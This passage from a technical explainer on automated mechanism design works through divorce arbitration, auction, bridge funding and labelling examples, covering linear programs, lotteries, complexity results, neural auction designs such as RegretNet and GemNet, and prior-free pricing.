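| Mechanism | Spouse | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lotteries | Either, low | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.4 |
| No lotteries | Either, high | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−10) = 78 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 |
| Lotteries | Husband, low | 0.91 | 0.91 |
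| Lotteries | Husband, high | 90 | 45.45 |
| Lotteries | Wife, low | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lotteries | Wife, high | 79.09 | 34.55 |

For example, under the lottery mechanism, an honest low husband can get the painting only if his wife is also low, so his expected payoff is 0.8 × 25/44 × 2 = 0.91. If he claims to be high, he gets the painting if his wife is low and enters the burning lottery if she is high. His expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (6/11 × 2 − 5/11 × 10), which is also 0.91.

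Burning the painting with certainty would not work if honesty had to be a dominant strategy. A high-type husband who knew that his wife had reported high would report low and let her have the painting, because his reward would then be 0 instead of −10.

### What private rewards cost

The three mechanisms lose 15.68, 4.80 and 2.18 compared with an arbitrator who knows the types. Both Bayesian mechanisms lose value only when both spouses are high types. The arbitrator never wants to burn the painting in that case, but needs the threat of burning it to stop low types from claiming to be high. The threat works only if the couple believe the arbitrator will carry it out.

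The first mechanism does so badly because it combines dominant strategies with a ban on lotteries. Suppose the husband keeps the painting unless the wife reports high. If she does, she gets it with probability 5/6 and the arbitrator burns it with probability 1/6. A low wife who reports high expects 5/6 × 2 − 1/6 × 10 = 0, the same as from honesty, and a high wife clearly gains by being honest. The husband's report changes nothing. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and the expected total is

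0.8 × 21.6 + 0.2 × (5/6 × 100 − 1/6 × 20) = 33.28.

This is more than the Bayesian mechanism without lotteries achieves.

Payments can replace the threat with a smaller loss of value. When Conitzer and Sandholm allowed them, the best deterministic mechanism in dominant strategies gave the painting to the wife and charged her 2 if she reported high, and otherwise gave it to the husband. The painting always goes to a spouse who values it most. Even if the 2 counts as a loss, the expected total is 36.88.

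In another version, the arbitrator wants only to collect money from the couple, who can refuse to take part. The arbitrator burns the painting when both spouses report low and pays each of them 10 in compensation. A high spouse then has no reason to report low, so the arbitrator can charge a high spouse the full 100 for the painting. The average profit is 23.2.

### Why lotteries make the search easier

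Without lotteries, the divorce has 4⁴ = 256 possible mechanisms, few enough to check one by one. An auction with three bidders, eight types each and 16 ways to allocate the items has 512 possible combinations of reports and therefore 16⁵¹² possible allocation rules. Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether any method could always find the best rule quickly. The answer depends on the designer's objective and on whether the mechanism may use payments.

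| Designer's objective | Payments | Finding the best mechanism without lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Total value to the agents | No | NP-complete |
| Total value to the agents, if payments do not count as a loss | Yes | Easy, because VCG is optimal |
| Revenue, when agents can refuse | Yes | NP-complete |
| The designer's own ranking of outcomes, when agents can refuse | No | NP-complete |
| A general function of the types and the outcome | Yes | NP-complete |

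The results assume a fixed number of agents. The four hard cases stay hard even if all types are equally likely and only one agent has private information. With one such agent, dominant-strategy and Bayesian truthfulness are the same condition, so the hardness results apply to both.

With lotteries, a computer can find the best mechanism in polynomial time in every row of the table. This means that, for a fixed number of agents, the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of types and outcomes. The number of agents must be fixed because n agents with T types each can send Tⁿ different sets of reports, which is over a billion for ten agents with eight types each.

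Conitzer and Sandholm prove the hardness of the first case by turning a known hard puzzle, called MINSAT, into a mechanism design problem. The puzzle has a number of switches and a list of conditions, such as "x is on or y is off". The aim is to set the switches so that as few conditions as possible hold. The matching design problem has one agent who reports a type and a second agent whose type everyone knows. The first agent has one possible type for each switch and one for each condition:

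- A switch type has two favourite outcomes, "on" and "off". They are worth so much that a good enough mechanism must give the type one of them, and this choice sets the switch.
- For a condition type, the designer can choose a safe outcome, worth 1 to this agent, or a bonus outcome, worth 0 to this agent and 2 to the second agent. The bonus outcome has the higher total.
- A condition type also gets 1 from any switch setting that makes its condition true. If the mechanism uses such a setting, an agent who would receive the bonus outcome will pretend to be the switch type instead.

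The designer can therefore choose the bonus outcome only for conditions that the switches leave false. The best mechanism makes as few conditions true as possible, so a fast method for finding it would also solve MINSAT.

Suppose there are two switches and four conditions: "x on or y on", "x on or y off", "x off or y on" and "x off or y off". Every setting of the switches makes exactly three conditions true. The designer has to choose the safe outcome for those three and can choose the bonus outcome for the fourth, so the totals for the four condition types add to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5.

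If the designer can use lotteries, each switch can be on with probability ½. A condition type that pretends to be a switch type then gets only ½ on average. To keep it honest, the designer can choose the safe outcome and the bonus outcome with probability ½ each. Each condition type then has an average total of 1.5, so the four types add up to 6.

Lotteries also remove the need to search through all-or-nothing combinations. If two mechanisms are truthful, running one of them at random is truthful too, because honesty is best in both. A designer who has a truthful mechanism can therefore move towards any better one by gradually raising the better one's probability, and every step is truthful. The search can't get stuck at a mechanism that looks best only because no small change improves it. Without lotteries, changing one outcome may break truthfulness unless the designer changes several others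 at once.

Conitzer and Sandholm point out that this contrast almost proves that lotteries sometimes improve the result. If they never did, solving the easy problem would also answer the hard one, and every NP-complete problem would have a fast solution, which few computer scientists believe.

Later work has found the same contrast in other settings. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) gives linear programs for some versions of the problem in auctions where a bidder's value depends on what others know, but the general deterministic version is NP-hard. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) extends the linear program to a series of decisions and shows that a mechanism is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting at a single step.

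According to *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026), nobody knows whether a fast method can find the deterministic mechanism with the highest total value when transfers must sum to zero, honesty must be a dominant strategy and participation must be individually rational ex post. The question is open even for two agents whose types are all equally likely. Conitzer adds that a lottery would be unacceptable in many real applications, so the easy version of the problem, which allows lotteries, may not help there.

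### Auctions and a bridge

*Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* describes the first experiments, which used CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program. One test had a known answer. Two bidders want an item, and each values it at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. The program found that a seller who wants the most revenue should keep the item if both bids are below 0.5 and otherwise sell it to the higher bidder. This is effectively Myerson's 1981 auction, though Myerson found the rule for a whole class of cases and the program solved only this one. The auction earns an average of 0.5, compared with 0.3 under VCG.

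The best auction for several items was unknown. Conitzer and Sandholm had a computer design one for two items and two bidders. Each bidder could have a high or a low value for each item, and a bidder with high values for both got a bonus for winning both. The computed auction earned 3.9375 on average, while VCG earned 2.6875. It sometimes withheld an item that a bidder wanted, but never sold one to the wrong bidder.

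They also used the program to disprove a conjecture that sellers of several items never need lotteries. In their example, a single bidder wants only item A, only item B, or either one, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A bidder who wants only one item values it at 1, and a flexible bidder values either item at 0.75. Without lotteries, selling to the flexible bidder means offering a particular item for 0.75, and a bidder who wants only that item can then pretend to be flexible and pay the lower price. The highest expected revenue is 0.825. With lotteries, the seller can charge the flexible bidder 0.75 for a lottery that gives A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼. A bidder who wants only one item then gains nothing by pretending to be flexible, so the seller can charge 1 for either item, which raises expected revenue to 0.9.

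In another example, two residents decide whether to build a bridge that costs 6. The first values it at 1 with probability 0.4 or 10 with probability 0.6. The second values it at 2 with probability 0.6 or 11 with probability 0.4. The bridge is worth building unless both have their low value. The program found these Bayesian truthful payments:

| Values of residents 1 and 2 | Build? | Resident 1 pays | Resident 2 pays |
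|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 11 | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| 10, 2 | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| 10, 11 | Yes | 0.67 | 5.33 |

The payments always cover the cost exactly, and nobody pays more than the bridge is worth to them. A second resident with a value of 11 has the strongest temptation to lie, by reporting 2. Reporting honestly gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5.67 = 5.4, and lying gives 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so the resident gains nothing by lying.

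This mechanism is efficient, balances the budget, satisfies the Bayesian truthfulness constraints and is individually rational. In general, no mechanism can guarantee all four. That impossibility theorem covers a wide class of possible values, while each resident here has only two, though Sandholm says that automated design can "circumvent" the theorem. When Conitzer and Sandholm required honesty to be a dominant strategy, the best mechanism built the bridge only two-thirds of the time when the residents' values were 1 and 11. This lowered the expected gain from 6.72 to 6.40.

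### How large a case the computer could handle

Conitzer and Sandholm measured how many seconds it took to solve random cases with four outcomes and four types per agent. The objective was total reward, and there were no payments.

| Agents | Dominant, no lotteries | Dominant, lotteries | Bayesian, no lotteries | Bayesian, lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
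| 5 | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |

The easiest version, Bayesian with lotteries, took 33 seconds with seven agents. With eight, the program exceeded the 400-megabyte memory limit. Adding outcomes took little extra time, and a case with 100 outcomes finished in 1.56 seconds. Adding types took more time and memory. A case with 12 types took 68 seconds, and one with 14 exceeded the memory limit. Maximising revenue was much harder than maximising total reward. With four agents, dominant strategies and no lotteries, the computer had not finished after six hours.

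These times come from computers of the early 2000s. Faster machines can handle larger cases, but each extra agent still multiplies the number of possible reports. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that small cases can matter, since selling two Picassos could bring in as much as selling a million plane tickets. Designing their auction of two items to three bidders took 5.90 seconds with lotteries allowed, and the best auction without lotteries earned the same revenue.

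### Reliance on a prior

A computed mechanism depends on the designer's prior, which goes against the *Wilson doctrine* that a mechanism should not use a prior because designers often lack a reliable one. Sandholm replies that many designers know a lot. For instance, a large company that has bought from the same suppliers for years has statistics on their costs and would be foolish to ignore them. He adds that any auction that maximises revenue has to use a prior, even one designed by hand.

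The reply is convincing for the company but less so for the divorce. Bayesian truthfulness depends on the spouses' beliefs about each other, and after years of marriage they probably know more about each other than the arbitrator does. Under the Bayesian mechanism without lotteries, a low husband who knows that his wife is also low will claim to be high, because he then gets the painting instead of a half share.

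Optimisation also tends to remove any margin for error. The mechanism without lotteries keeps low spouses honest as long as each believes that the other is high with a probability of at least 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The lottery mechanism has a higher expected total but needs this probability to be at least 20 per cent, exactly the prior's figure. A low spouse who believes it is 19 per cent does better by claiming to be high. The dominant-strategy lottery, which gives a wife who reports high a 5/6 chance of the painting, keeps spouses honest whatever they believe about each other. Its expected total is only 1.82 lower than that of the best Bayesian mechanism, which an arbitrator who is unsure of the prior could find worth accepting.

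The list of types can be wrong too. Suppose the second resident values the bridge at 7, which the designer thought impossible. Reporting 2 gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 5 = 3, and reporting 11 gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.67 = 1.4, so the resident reports 2. If the first resident's value is 1, the town does not build the bridge, although the two together value it at 8.

### Strange rules

People may also reject a mechanism because it looks arbitrary. Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer examined this problem in *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, using groups that combine several ratings into one. Suppose three reviewers rate a conference paper and the organisers round the average. Two reviewers give it 4, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the third reviewer reports 3, the average is 3.67, which rounds to 4, but reporting 1 makes the average exactly 3.

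The computer found truthful alternatives to averaging, but some were hard to justify to reviewers. In one mechanism for two reviewers, ratings of 4 and 5 led to a result of 4, while 5 and 4 led to 5, so the result depended on which reviewer gave which rating. Jameson and colleagues could prevent this by requiring the mechanism to treat the reviewers alike. But nothing in the program favored simple mechanisms, and another one used probabilities such as 0.9594 and 0.2202 to achieve exactly the same expected results as tossing a coin to decide whose rating to use.

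Lotteries can also be awkward to run. If reviewers can change their ratings after the draw and request a new draw, someone who dislikes the result has a reason to make a small change and try again.

The computer sometimes found a familiar rule, such as the median for three reviewers who disliked a small error almost as much as a large one. The median stays truthful under many assumptions about how much reviewers dislike errors, whereas a computed mechanism may fail if the assumption used to compute it is slightly wrong.

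Jameson and colleagues also found that a manipulable rule can be good enough. In their tests with three reviewers and a five-point scale, they let one reviewer manipulate the average as much as possible, but one reviewer out of three could move it only by a limited amount. On a combined score for satisfaction and equality, the average still did about as well as the mechanism the computer had designed for that score, or slightly better.

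Sandholm answers that agents only need to know that taking part and telling the truth is their best choice, not how the whole mechanism works. Checking this is easier than finding the mechanism, because a wife of the low type only has to compare her expected rewards from two reports. But she needs to trust the rewards and probabilities used in the calculation, and under a Bayesian mechanism she also needs to trust that her husband will be honest. People may also object to a mechanism they understand, as the couple might object to burning the painting.

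*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the rules readable by having a language model write mechanisms as computer code rather than as long tables of probabilities. The system tests and improves the code, and a separate procedure corrects it to ensure properties such as truthfulness. The search is heuristic, so unlike the linear program, it does not guarantee the best mechanism.

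### Lying together

The truthfulness constraints prevent an agent from gaining by lying alone, but two agents may gain by lying together. The Bayesian mechanism without lotteries burns the painting when two high spouses report honestly, and each gets −10. If both report low, they own it jointly and get 50 each. They would have to trust each other, because a high husband who expects his wife to report low can get 100 by reporting high.

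Sandholm left this problem to future research. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) calls a mechanism *collusion-proof* if no group of agents can raise its total reward by misreporting together. A designer could add this condition to the linear program because it is also linear in the unknowns. The program would need an inequality for each group, combination of true types and joint lie, which is feasible for a few agents.

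But the extra constraints may rule out most of the useful mechanisms, and in some markets full protection is impossible. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) studies electricity auctions where power producers bid the prices they will accept. It points out that no mechanism can stop all the producers from raising their bids at once, so it offers a weaker guarantee. Producers who would lose with honest bids cannot profit by colluding, and no producer can profit by bidding under several names.

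## What if the case is large or the odds of each reward function are unknown?

The linear program for a single case has separate unknowns for every combination of reports, so it soon becomes too large to solve as the case grows. Suppose an auction has n bidders and m items, and each bidder may value each item at any of k amounts. Each bidder then has kᵐ possible types, and together the bidders can send kⁿᵐ different sets of reports, as Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) explain in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*. For each set, the unknowns are n × m probabilities for who gets which item, and n payments. The program also needs n × kⁿᵐ × kᵐ constraints to compare honesty with every false report and with staying out.

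The table shows the totals for k = 10, assuming that a bidder's value for several items is the sum of its values for each.

| Bidders | Items | Sets of reports | Unknowns | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 2 million |
| 3 | 2 | 1 million | 9 million | 300 million |
| 3 | 10 | 10³⁰ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |

Ten amounts per item is still a coarse grid. With two bidders and two items, doubling it to 20 multiplies the number of unknowns by 16 and the number of constraints by 64. Allowing lotteries doesn't solve this problem, because the number of types grows exponentially with the number of items.

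Methods for larger cases give up the guarantee of finding the best rules, and some also give up exact truthfulness.

### Adjusting a few numbers

A government that wants more revenue is more likely to change a tax rate than to replace the tax system. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012) use this example in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* to argue for searching within a fixed family of rules that differ only in a few numbers. Their procedure has five steps:

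1. Choose a setting of the numbers.
2. Predict how the agents would play, by computing best responses repeatedly until the strategies stop changing.
3. Estimate the system objective and check the constraints on random draws of the agents' types.
4. Repeat with other settings. The search occasionally accepts a worse setting, so that it doesn't get stuck.
5. Return the best setting found.

In one test, two people disagree over two options. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets their way but pays the other *a* times the winning bid plus *b* times the losing bid. Getting their way is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, with all values equally likely. The designer wants to make the winner's and loser's average rewards as close as possible.

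The search returned a = 0 and b = 1, so the winner pays the loser's bid. In equilibrium, a person with value t bids t/3 + 1/6. The winner's reward then averages 7/18 and the loser's 5/18, a gap of 1/9. The only truthful rule in the family has a = 1/3 and b = 0, and its gap is 2/9.

This result doesn't contradict the revelation principle. An interface that bids for both people would charge the winner a third of the loser's value plus 1/6. This rule is truthful and has the same gap of 1/9. But the fixed 1/6 puts it outside the family, so a designer who may only change a and b can't use it.

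With continuous values, the computer can't check a constraint for every type, so Vorobeychik and colleagues check it on randomly drawn types and calculate how many draws are needed. For example, 58 draws without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that the constraint fails for at most 5 per cent of types, assuming every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The method therefore finds a good setting within the family, with constraints that probably hold for most types. It was limited to two-player games because the program that predicted the players' behaviour could handle no more than two.

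### Training a network to discourage lying

A neural network can represent far more rules than two numbers can. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes the bids as input and outputs the payments and the probability that each bidder gets each item. It never charges a bidder more than the reported value of what the bidder gets, so honest bidders have no reason to stay away. Bidders may still gain by misreporting their values, so the training penalises such gains.

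The penalty depends on each bidder's *regret*, the most it could gain by lying while the other reports stay the same. In the notation of the linear program,

rgtᵢ(θ) = max_θ̂ᵢ Uᵢ(θ̂ᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(θᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

If the bidders with values of 10, 7 and 3 bid honestly in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, the first earns 0. It could have earned almost 3 by bidding just over 7, so its regret is 3. A mechanism in which every agent has zero regret for every set of types is truthful in dominant strategies. (This is different from a learning agent's regret.)

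The training adjusts the network's weights w to minimise

−(average revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢ Rᵢ(w) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Rᵢ(w)²,

where Rᵢ(w) is bidder i's average regret over sets of types drawn from the prior. For each set, the computer first searches for every bidder's best lie, then changes the weights to raise revenue and make those lies less profitable. From time to time, it increases each λᵢ by ρRᵢ(w). If a bidder's regret stays above zero, the penalty for it keeps growing.

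The weak point is the search for the best lie, which starts from random false bids and improves each one in small steps, so it can miss the best lie and underestimate regret. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for several networks with better starting points. These were the most profitable lies found by trying a thousand false bids on one item at a time while keeping the bids on the other items honest.

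They tested RegretNet and two successors, ALGNet and RegretFormer. ALGNet, from *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), trains a second network to find the lies. RegretFormer had been tested with only one starting point per search. The table gives the results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

| Network | Reported regret | Regret found by You and colleagues | Revenue |
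|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGNet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's higher revenue depends on bidders being honest when they could gain a lot by lying. ALGNet's reported regret was also certainly too low, because a bidder could gain 0.0022 by lying about a single item. Even the new figures are minimums, since a better search might find more profitable lies. For five bidders and ten items, a thorough search with random starting points took 217 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for You and colleagues' method.

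*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) reports that a newer network of this kind earns an average revenue of 12.12 with two bidders and five items whose values depend on which ones a bidder gets together, compared with 6.99 for VCG. This network is also only approximately truthful, so how much of the gain a seller would keep depends on how well the search for lies worked.

### Rules that are truthful by construction

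A designer can avoid the search for lies by considering only truthful rules. One way is to offer each bidder a *menu*, a list of items or lotteries with a price for each. *BundleFlow* (2025) gives two conditions that make a menu truthful: the bidder's own report must not affect the menu, and the mechanism must give the bidder the best entry according to that report. A false report then cannot get the bidder a better entry than the truth would.

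The earlier auction with a flexible bidder works this way. Its menu offers item A for 1, item B for 1, a lottery between them for 0.75, or nothing for 0. With a single bidder, a network can adjust the entries and prices to raise revenue, and the bidder never gains by lying, whatever menu the network produces.

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' reports, but two bidders might then choose the same item. GemNet, a 2024 system, trains the menus first and then corrects the prices. At each point on a grid of possible values, it makes every bidder prefer an entry compatible with the others' choices, by a margin wide enough to prevent conflicts between grid points too. *BundleFlow* produces menus for one bidder who values combinations of items, and identifies the computation needed for this price correction as the main obstacle to handling several such bidders. *MenuNet*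 (2026) uses menus in matching markets with quotas.

GemNet's menus are truthful, but its training doesn't show whether a better auction exists. Jiang and colleagues addressed this by calculating a limit on the revenue of any truthful auction. They rely on *virtual values*. In the simplest case, a bidder with value v has the virtual value

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that the value is at most v, and f(v) is the density at v. The subtracted part reflects what the seller must leave to bidders with higher values to stop them from pretending to have this one. If a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. Its average, with negative values counted as zero, is 0.25, exactly the revenue from the best fixed price of 0.5.

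With several items, a designer can calculate virtual values in many ways, and each valid way gives an upper limit on revenue. Jiang and colleagues built a network that can only produce valid virtual values, and trained it to find the lowest limit. For two items and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, GemNet's revenue was within 1.8 per cent of the limit with two bidders and 3.7 per cent with three. For other continuous distributions, the limit needs a correction that is large unless the grid is fine.

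They also found that RegretNet can earn more than any truthful auction. In one example, two bidders each value each of two items at 3 or 7, and the best truthful auction earns 12.74 on average. GemNet matched this figure, while RegretNet earned 12.81 with a regret of about 0.01.

*Affine maximisers* are another family of truthful rules. They generalise VCG by giving each agent i a positive weight wᵢ and each outcome o a bonus b(o), called a boost. The mechanism chooses the outcome o* that maximises

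Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o) + b(o),

and agent i pays

(1/wᵢ) × { maxₒ [Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o) + b(o)] − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o*) + b(o*)] }.

The proof of truthfulness is the same as for Groves payments, with the weighted total plus the boost in place of the plain total.

If a seller of one item gives a boost of 0.5 to keeping it, the result is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5. Weights favour particular bidders. For example, a bidder with a weight of 2 who values the item at 6 beats a bidder with a weight of 1 who values it at 10, and pays 10/2 = 5.

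According to Roberts' theorem, if there are at least three outcomes and agents may place any values on them, only affine maximisers can be truthful in dominant strategies. But auctions usually restrict the possible values, because a bidder doesn't care which of its rivals gets an item. Other truthful rules are then possible, and the best affine maximiser may not be the best auction.

Some designers start with rules that may not be truthful and repair them. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) describes a repair for RegretNet that ensures a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. If each bidder has only one private number, Myerson's theory then gives the truthful payments, which replace the ones the network learned. The part of the network that allocates the items must be very small so that a solver can check it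 completely.

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, a language model writes mechanisms as code. These mechanisms also need repair, and each kind of problem needs its own procedure.

### When one decision leads to another

Many mechanisms involve a series of decisions. A seller with two identical items may sell one today and the other tomorrow, and today's buyer may not want a second. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of such problems, each action produces rewards and determines the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* specifies the action to take in each state.

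Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024) extend affine maximisers to this setting in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*. The agents report their reward functions once, at the start, and the mechanism then takes all the actions. It chooses the policy with the highest expected total of weighted rewards and boosts over time. The payments follow the same formula as before, with policies in place of outcomes. This makes the mechanism truthful for any weights and boosts, but participation is individually rational only on average over random events, so an unlucky agent can end up worse off than if it had stayed out.

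For each set of reports, an inner program finds the best policy, and an outer search adjusts the weights and boosts to improve the designer's own objective, such as revenue. When two identical items are sold one after the other to three bidders who each want one, VCG earns 0.50 on average, and the best mechanism that Curry and colleagues found earns 0.68. A reserve price of 0.5 for each item would earn 0.72. Boosts can produce this rule, so the outer search did not find the best affine maximiser.

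In a scheduling problem where tasks arrive one at a time, the best mechanisms shortened the finishing time by 2 to 17 per cent compared with VCG. The largest gain came with two workers of different speeds and five tasks.

Sometimes the designer can only recommend actions. For example, a navigation app collects destinations and suggests routes, but drivers choose whether to follow them. Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, train a network to recommend a policy to each agent, without payments. An agent may both lie about its type and ignore the recommendation. A driver might report a false destination to send others away from a road, then take that road. Training therefore includes a search for the most profitable combination of a lie and a different policy.

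It also checks what an agent could gain by not reporting when it knows what the mechanism would recommend to the others. These checks are learning problems, so the result is only approximately truthful. In tests that included lane changing and congestion, the agents' total reward was competitive with that of teams trained to cooperate, and agents had much less to gain by deviating. The designer needs a simulator of the environment and must know the prior.

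### Selling without a prior

Sandholm's reply to the Wilson doctrine concerned auctions that maximise revenue. A seller who wants only to come close to the maximum may need very little information, and in some cases no prior.

Suppose two bidders have independent values, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller runs a second-price auction with reserve price r. With probability 2r(1 − r), exactly one bidder has a value above r and pays r. With probability (1 − r)², both do, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages r + (1 − r)/3. The average revenue is therefore

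2r(1 − r) × r + (1 − r)² × [r + (1 − r)/3] = 1/3 + r² − 4r³/3.

| Reserve price | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.171 |

Small mistakes in setting the reserve cost the seller little, but a reserve above 0.75 earns the seller less than no reserve. Bidders do best by bidding honestly whatever the reserve, so a wrong prior costs the seller money but doesn't make the bids unreliable.

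The seller could instead look for a third bidder. The second-highest of three values averages 0.5, so an auction with three bidders and no reserve earns more than the best auction with two. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved more generally in 1996 that a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the best possible auction with n, provided that all bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution and virtual values rise with values.

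A short proof compares two auctions with n + 1 bidders that always sell the item. The first runs the best auction for n bidders and gives the item free to the extra bidder if none of them buys it, so it earns the same revenue as the best auction for n bidders. The second is the ordinary second-price auction. It always sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, so no truthful auction that always sells, including the first, can earn more.

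Without the condition on virtual values, adding a bidder can earn the seller less than setting a good price. Suppose nine bidders in ten value an item at about 1 and the tenth at about 100. A seller facing one bidder can charge just under 100 and earn about 10 on average. With two bidders and no reserve, the price is the lower of their two values, which is high only one time in a hundred, so average revenue is about 2. Extra bidders may also be hard to find, especially ones as keen as those already present.

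Past values can replace the prior. Under Bulow and Klemperer's conditions, a seller facing one buyer can use a single past buyer's value as the price and earn, on average, at least half as much as with the best price. This follows from a second-price auction with two bidders, where each bidder effectively faces the other's value as a price. On average, the two together bring in at least as much as the best price earns from one buyer, so each brings in at least half of that. If values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a price copied from a random past buyer earns 1/6 on average, two-thirds of the 1/4 that the best price earns.

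Getting close to the maximum revenue takes many more past values. Suppose the seller knows only that one buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, and chooses the price that would have earned the most from N past buyers. The expected revenue at price p is p times the probability that the value is at least p. Since p is at most 1, the error in the seller's revenue estimate is no larger than the error in its estimate of that probability. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, with 95 per cent confidence, the largest error at any price is at most √(ln 40 / (2N)). The chosen price then earns at most twice this amount less than the best price. About 3,000 past values are therefore enough to come within 0.05 of the best revenue, and about 74,000 to come within 0.01, whatever the distribution.

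These guarantees cover the worst case, and a seller will usually need fewer samples. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden showed in 2015 that if values have no upper limit but virtual values rise with values, the number of samples needed to come within a fraction ε of the best revenue grows roughly as 1/ε³.

The past values must have been reported honestly, which is doubtful if the same bidders return, because a bidder who knows that today's bid will influence tomorrow's reserve has a reason to bid low. A seller with many copies of a product can avoid this by splitting the bidders into two groups at random and using each group's bids to set the price for the other, so that nobody's bid affects their own price. If the first group bids 10, 8, 8, 3 and 2, the best single price for that group is 8, so the seller charges the second group 8.

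### Learning what the agents believe

The second-price auction is truthful without a prior, so an auctioneer with a poor prior can still rely on the bids. In other problems, the designer lacks the knowledge needed to set payments that make agents truthful. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) study such a case in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, where a principal pays N agents to label T images. Looking at an image costs an agent c. An agent's type is what it sees, and it may lie about this or answer without looking. The principal doesn't know the right labels or how accurate the agents are.

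The principal can use *peer prediction*, which compares the agents' answers and pays them for agreeing. Suppose each image is equally likely to show a cat or a tiger, two agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, and looking costs 0.1. If both look, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The cheapest payments that support truthful answers are 5/32 for agreeing and −5/32 for disagreeing. An honest agent then receives (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1 on average, which equals the cost of looking, while an agent that doesn't look receives 0 on average.

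But this payment fails if the principal has overestimated the agents' accuracy. If the agents are right only 80 per cent of the time, they agree with probability 0.68, and the payment averages 0.056, which is too little to cover the cost of looking. Payments of 1 and −1 would still keep them honest but would be much more expensive.

Han and colleagues therefore begin with generous payments and reduce them as the principal learns. The principal first buys the correct labels for some images and pays agents for matching them. It uses the agents' reports to estimate how likely one agent is to see each label, given what another saw. A linear program then finds payments that keep the agents honest for every set of probabilities close to the estimate. The principal repeats the calculation at longer and longer intervals. As it collects more reports, the range of probabilities it must allow for narrows,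 and it can reduce the safety margin in the payments.

The principal can choose in advance the probability, such as 99.9 per cent, that working and reporting honestly is each agent's best response in every round. The total paid above the agents' costs then grows as N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so this excess is about ten times as large for a hundred times as many images. Han and colleagues prove that no method with a similar guarantee of honesty achieves slower growth in every case.

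The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Agents are risk-neutral and care only about the current round, so they don't lie now to raise later payments.
- Their accuracy stays the same over time, although the safety margin allows for small changes.
- They are sufficiently more likely to see the correct label than a wrong one, and what one agent sees carries enough information about what another will see.
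- Correct labels are available during the first phase.

Also, honesty is a best response only if the other agents are honest. In the cat and tiger example, two agents who write "cat" every time would always agree and earn 5/32 without looking, which is more than they gain from honest work. Random pairing makes this harder to arrange, but doesn't help if everyone adopts the same habit.

In 1,000 simulations with three agents, three labels and a million images, Han and colleagues found no round in which an agent could have gained by lying or by not looking. The simulated agents were always honest, so this tested the payments and not how agents would react to them. The first phase used roughly 100,000 correct labels at 3 each. These cost about 300,000 in total, a third of the 900,000 that the agents' own work cost over the whole run. Han and colleagues set the length of this phase and the safety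 margins using the agents' true probabilities, which a real principal would not know.

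## What if the designer can only add payments to existing rewards?

Some designers know roughly what the agents want and cannot change it, but can add a bonus or a charge that depends on what the agents do. The agents still choose their own actions. The city in the earlier example, which knows the two drivers' rewards, could pay one of them to take the ring road even if it had no power to charge tolls.

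### The cheapest promise

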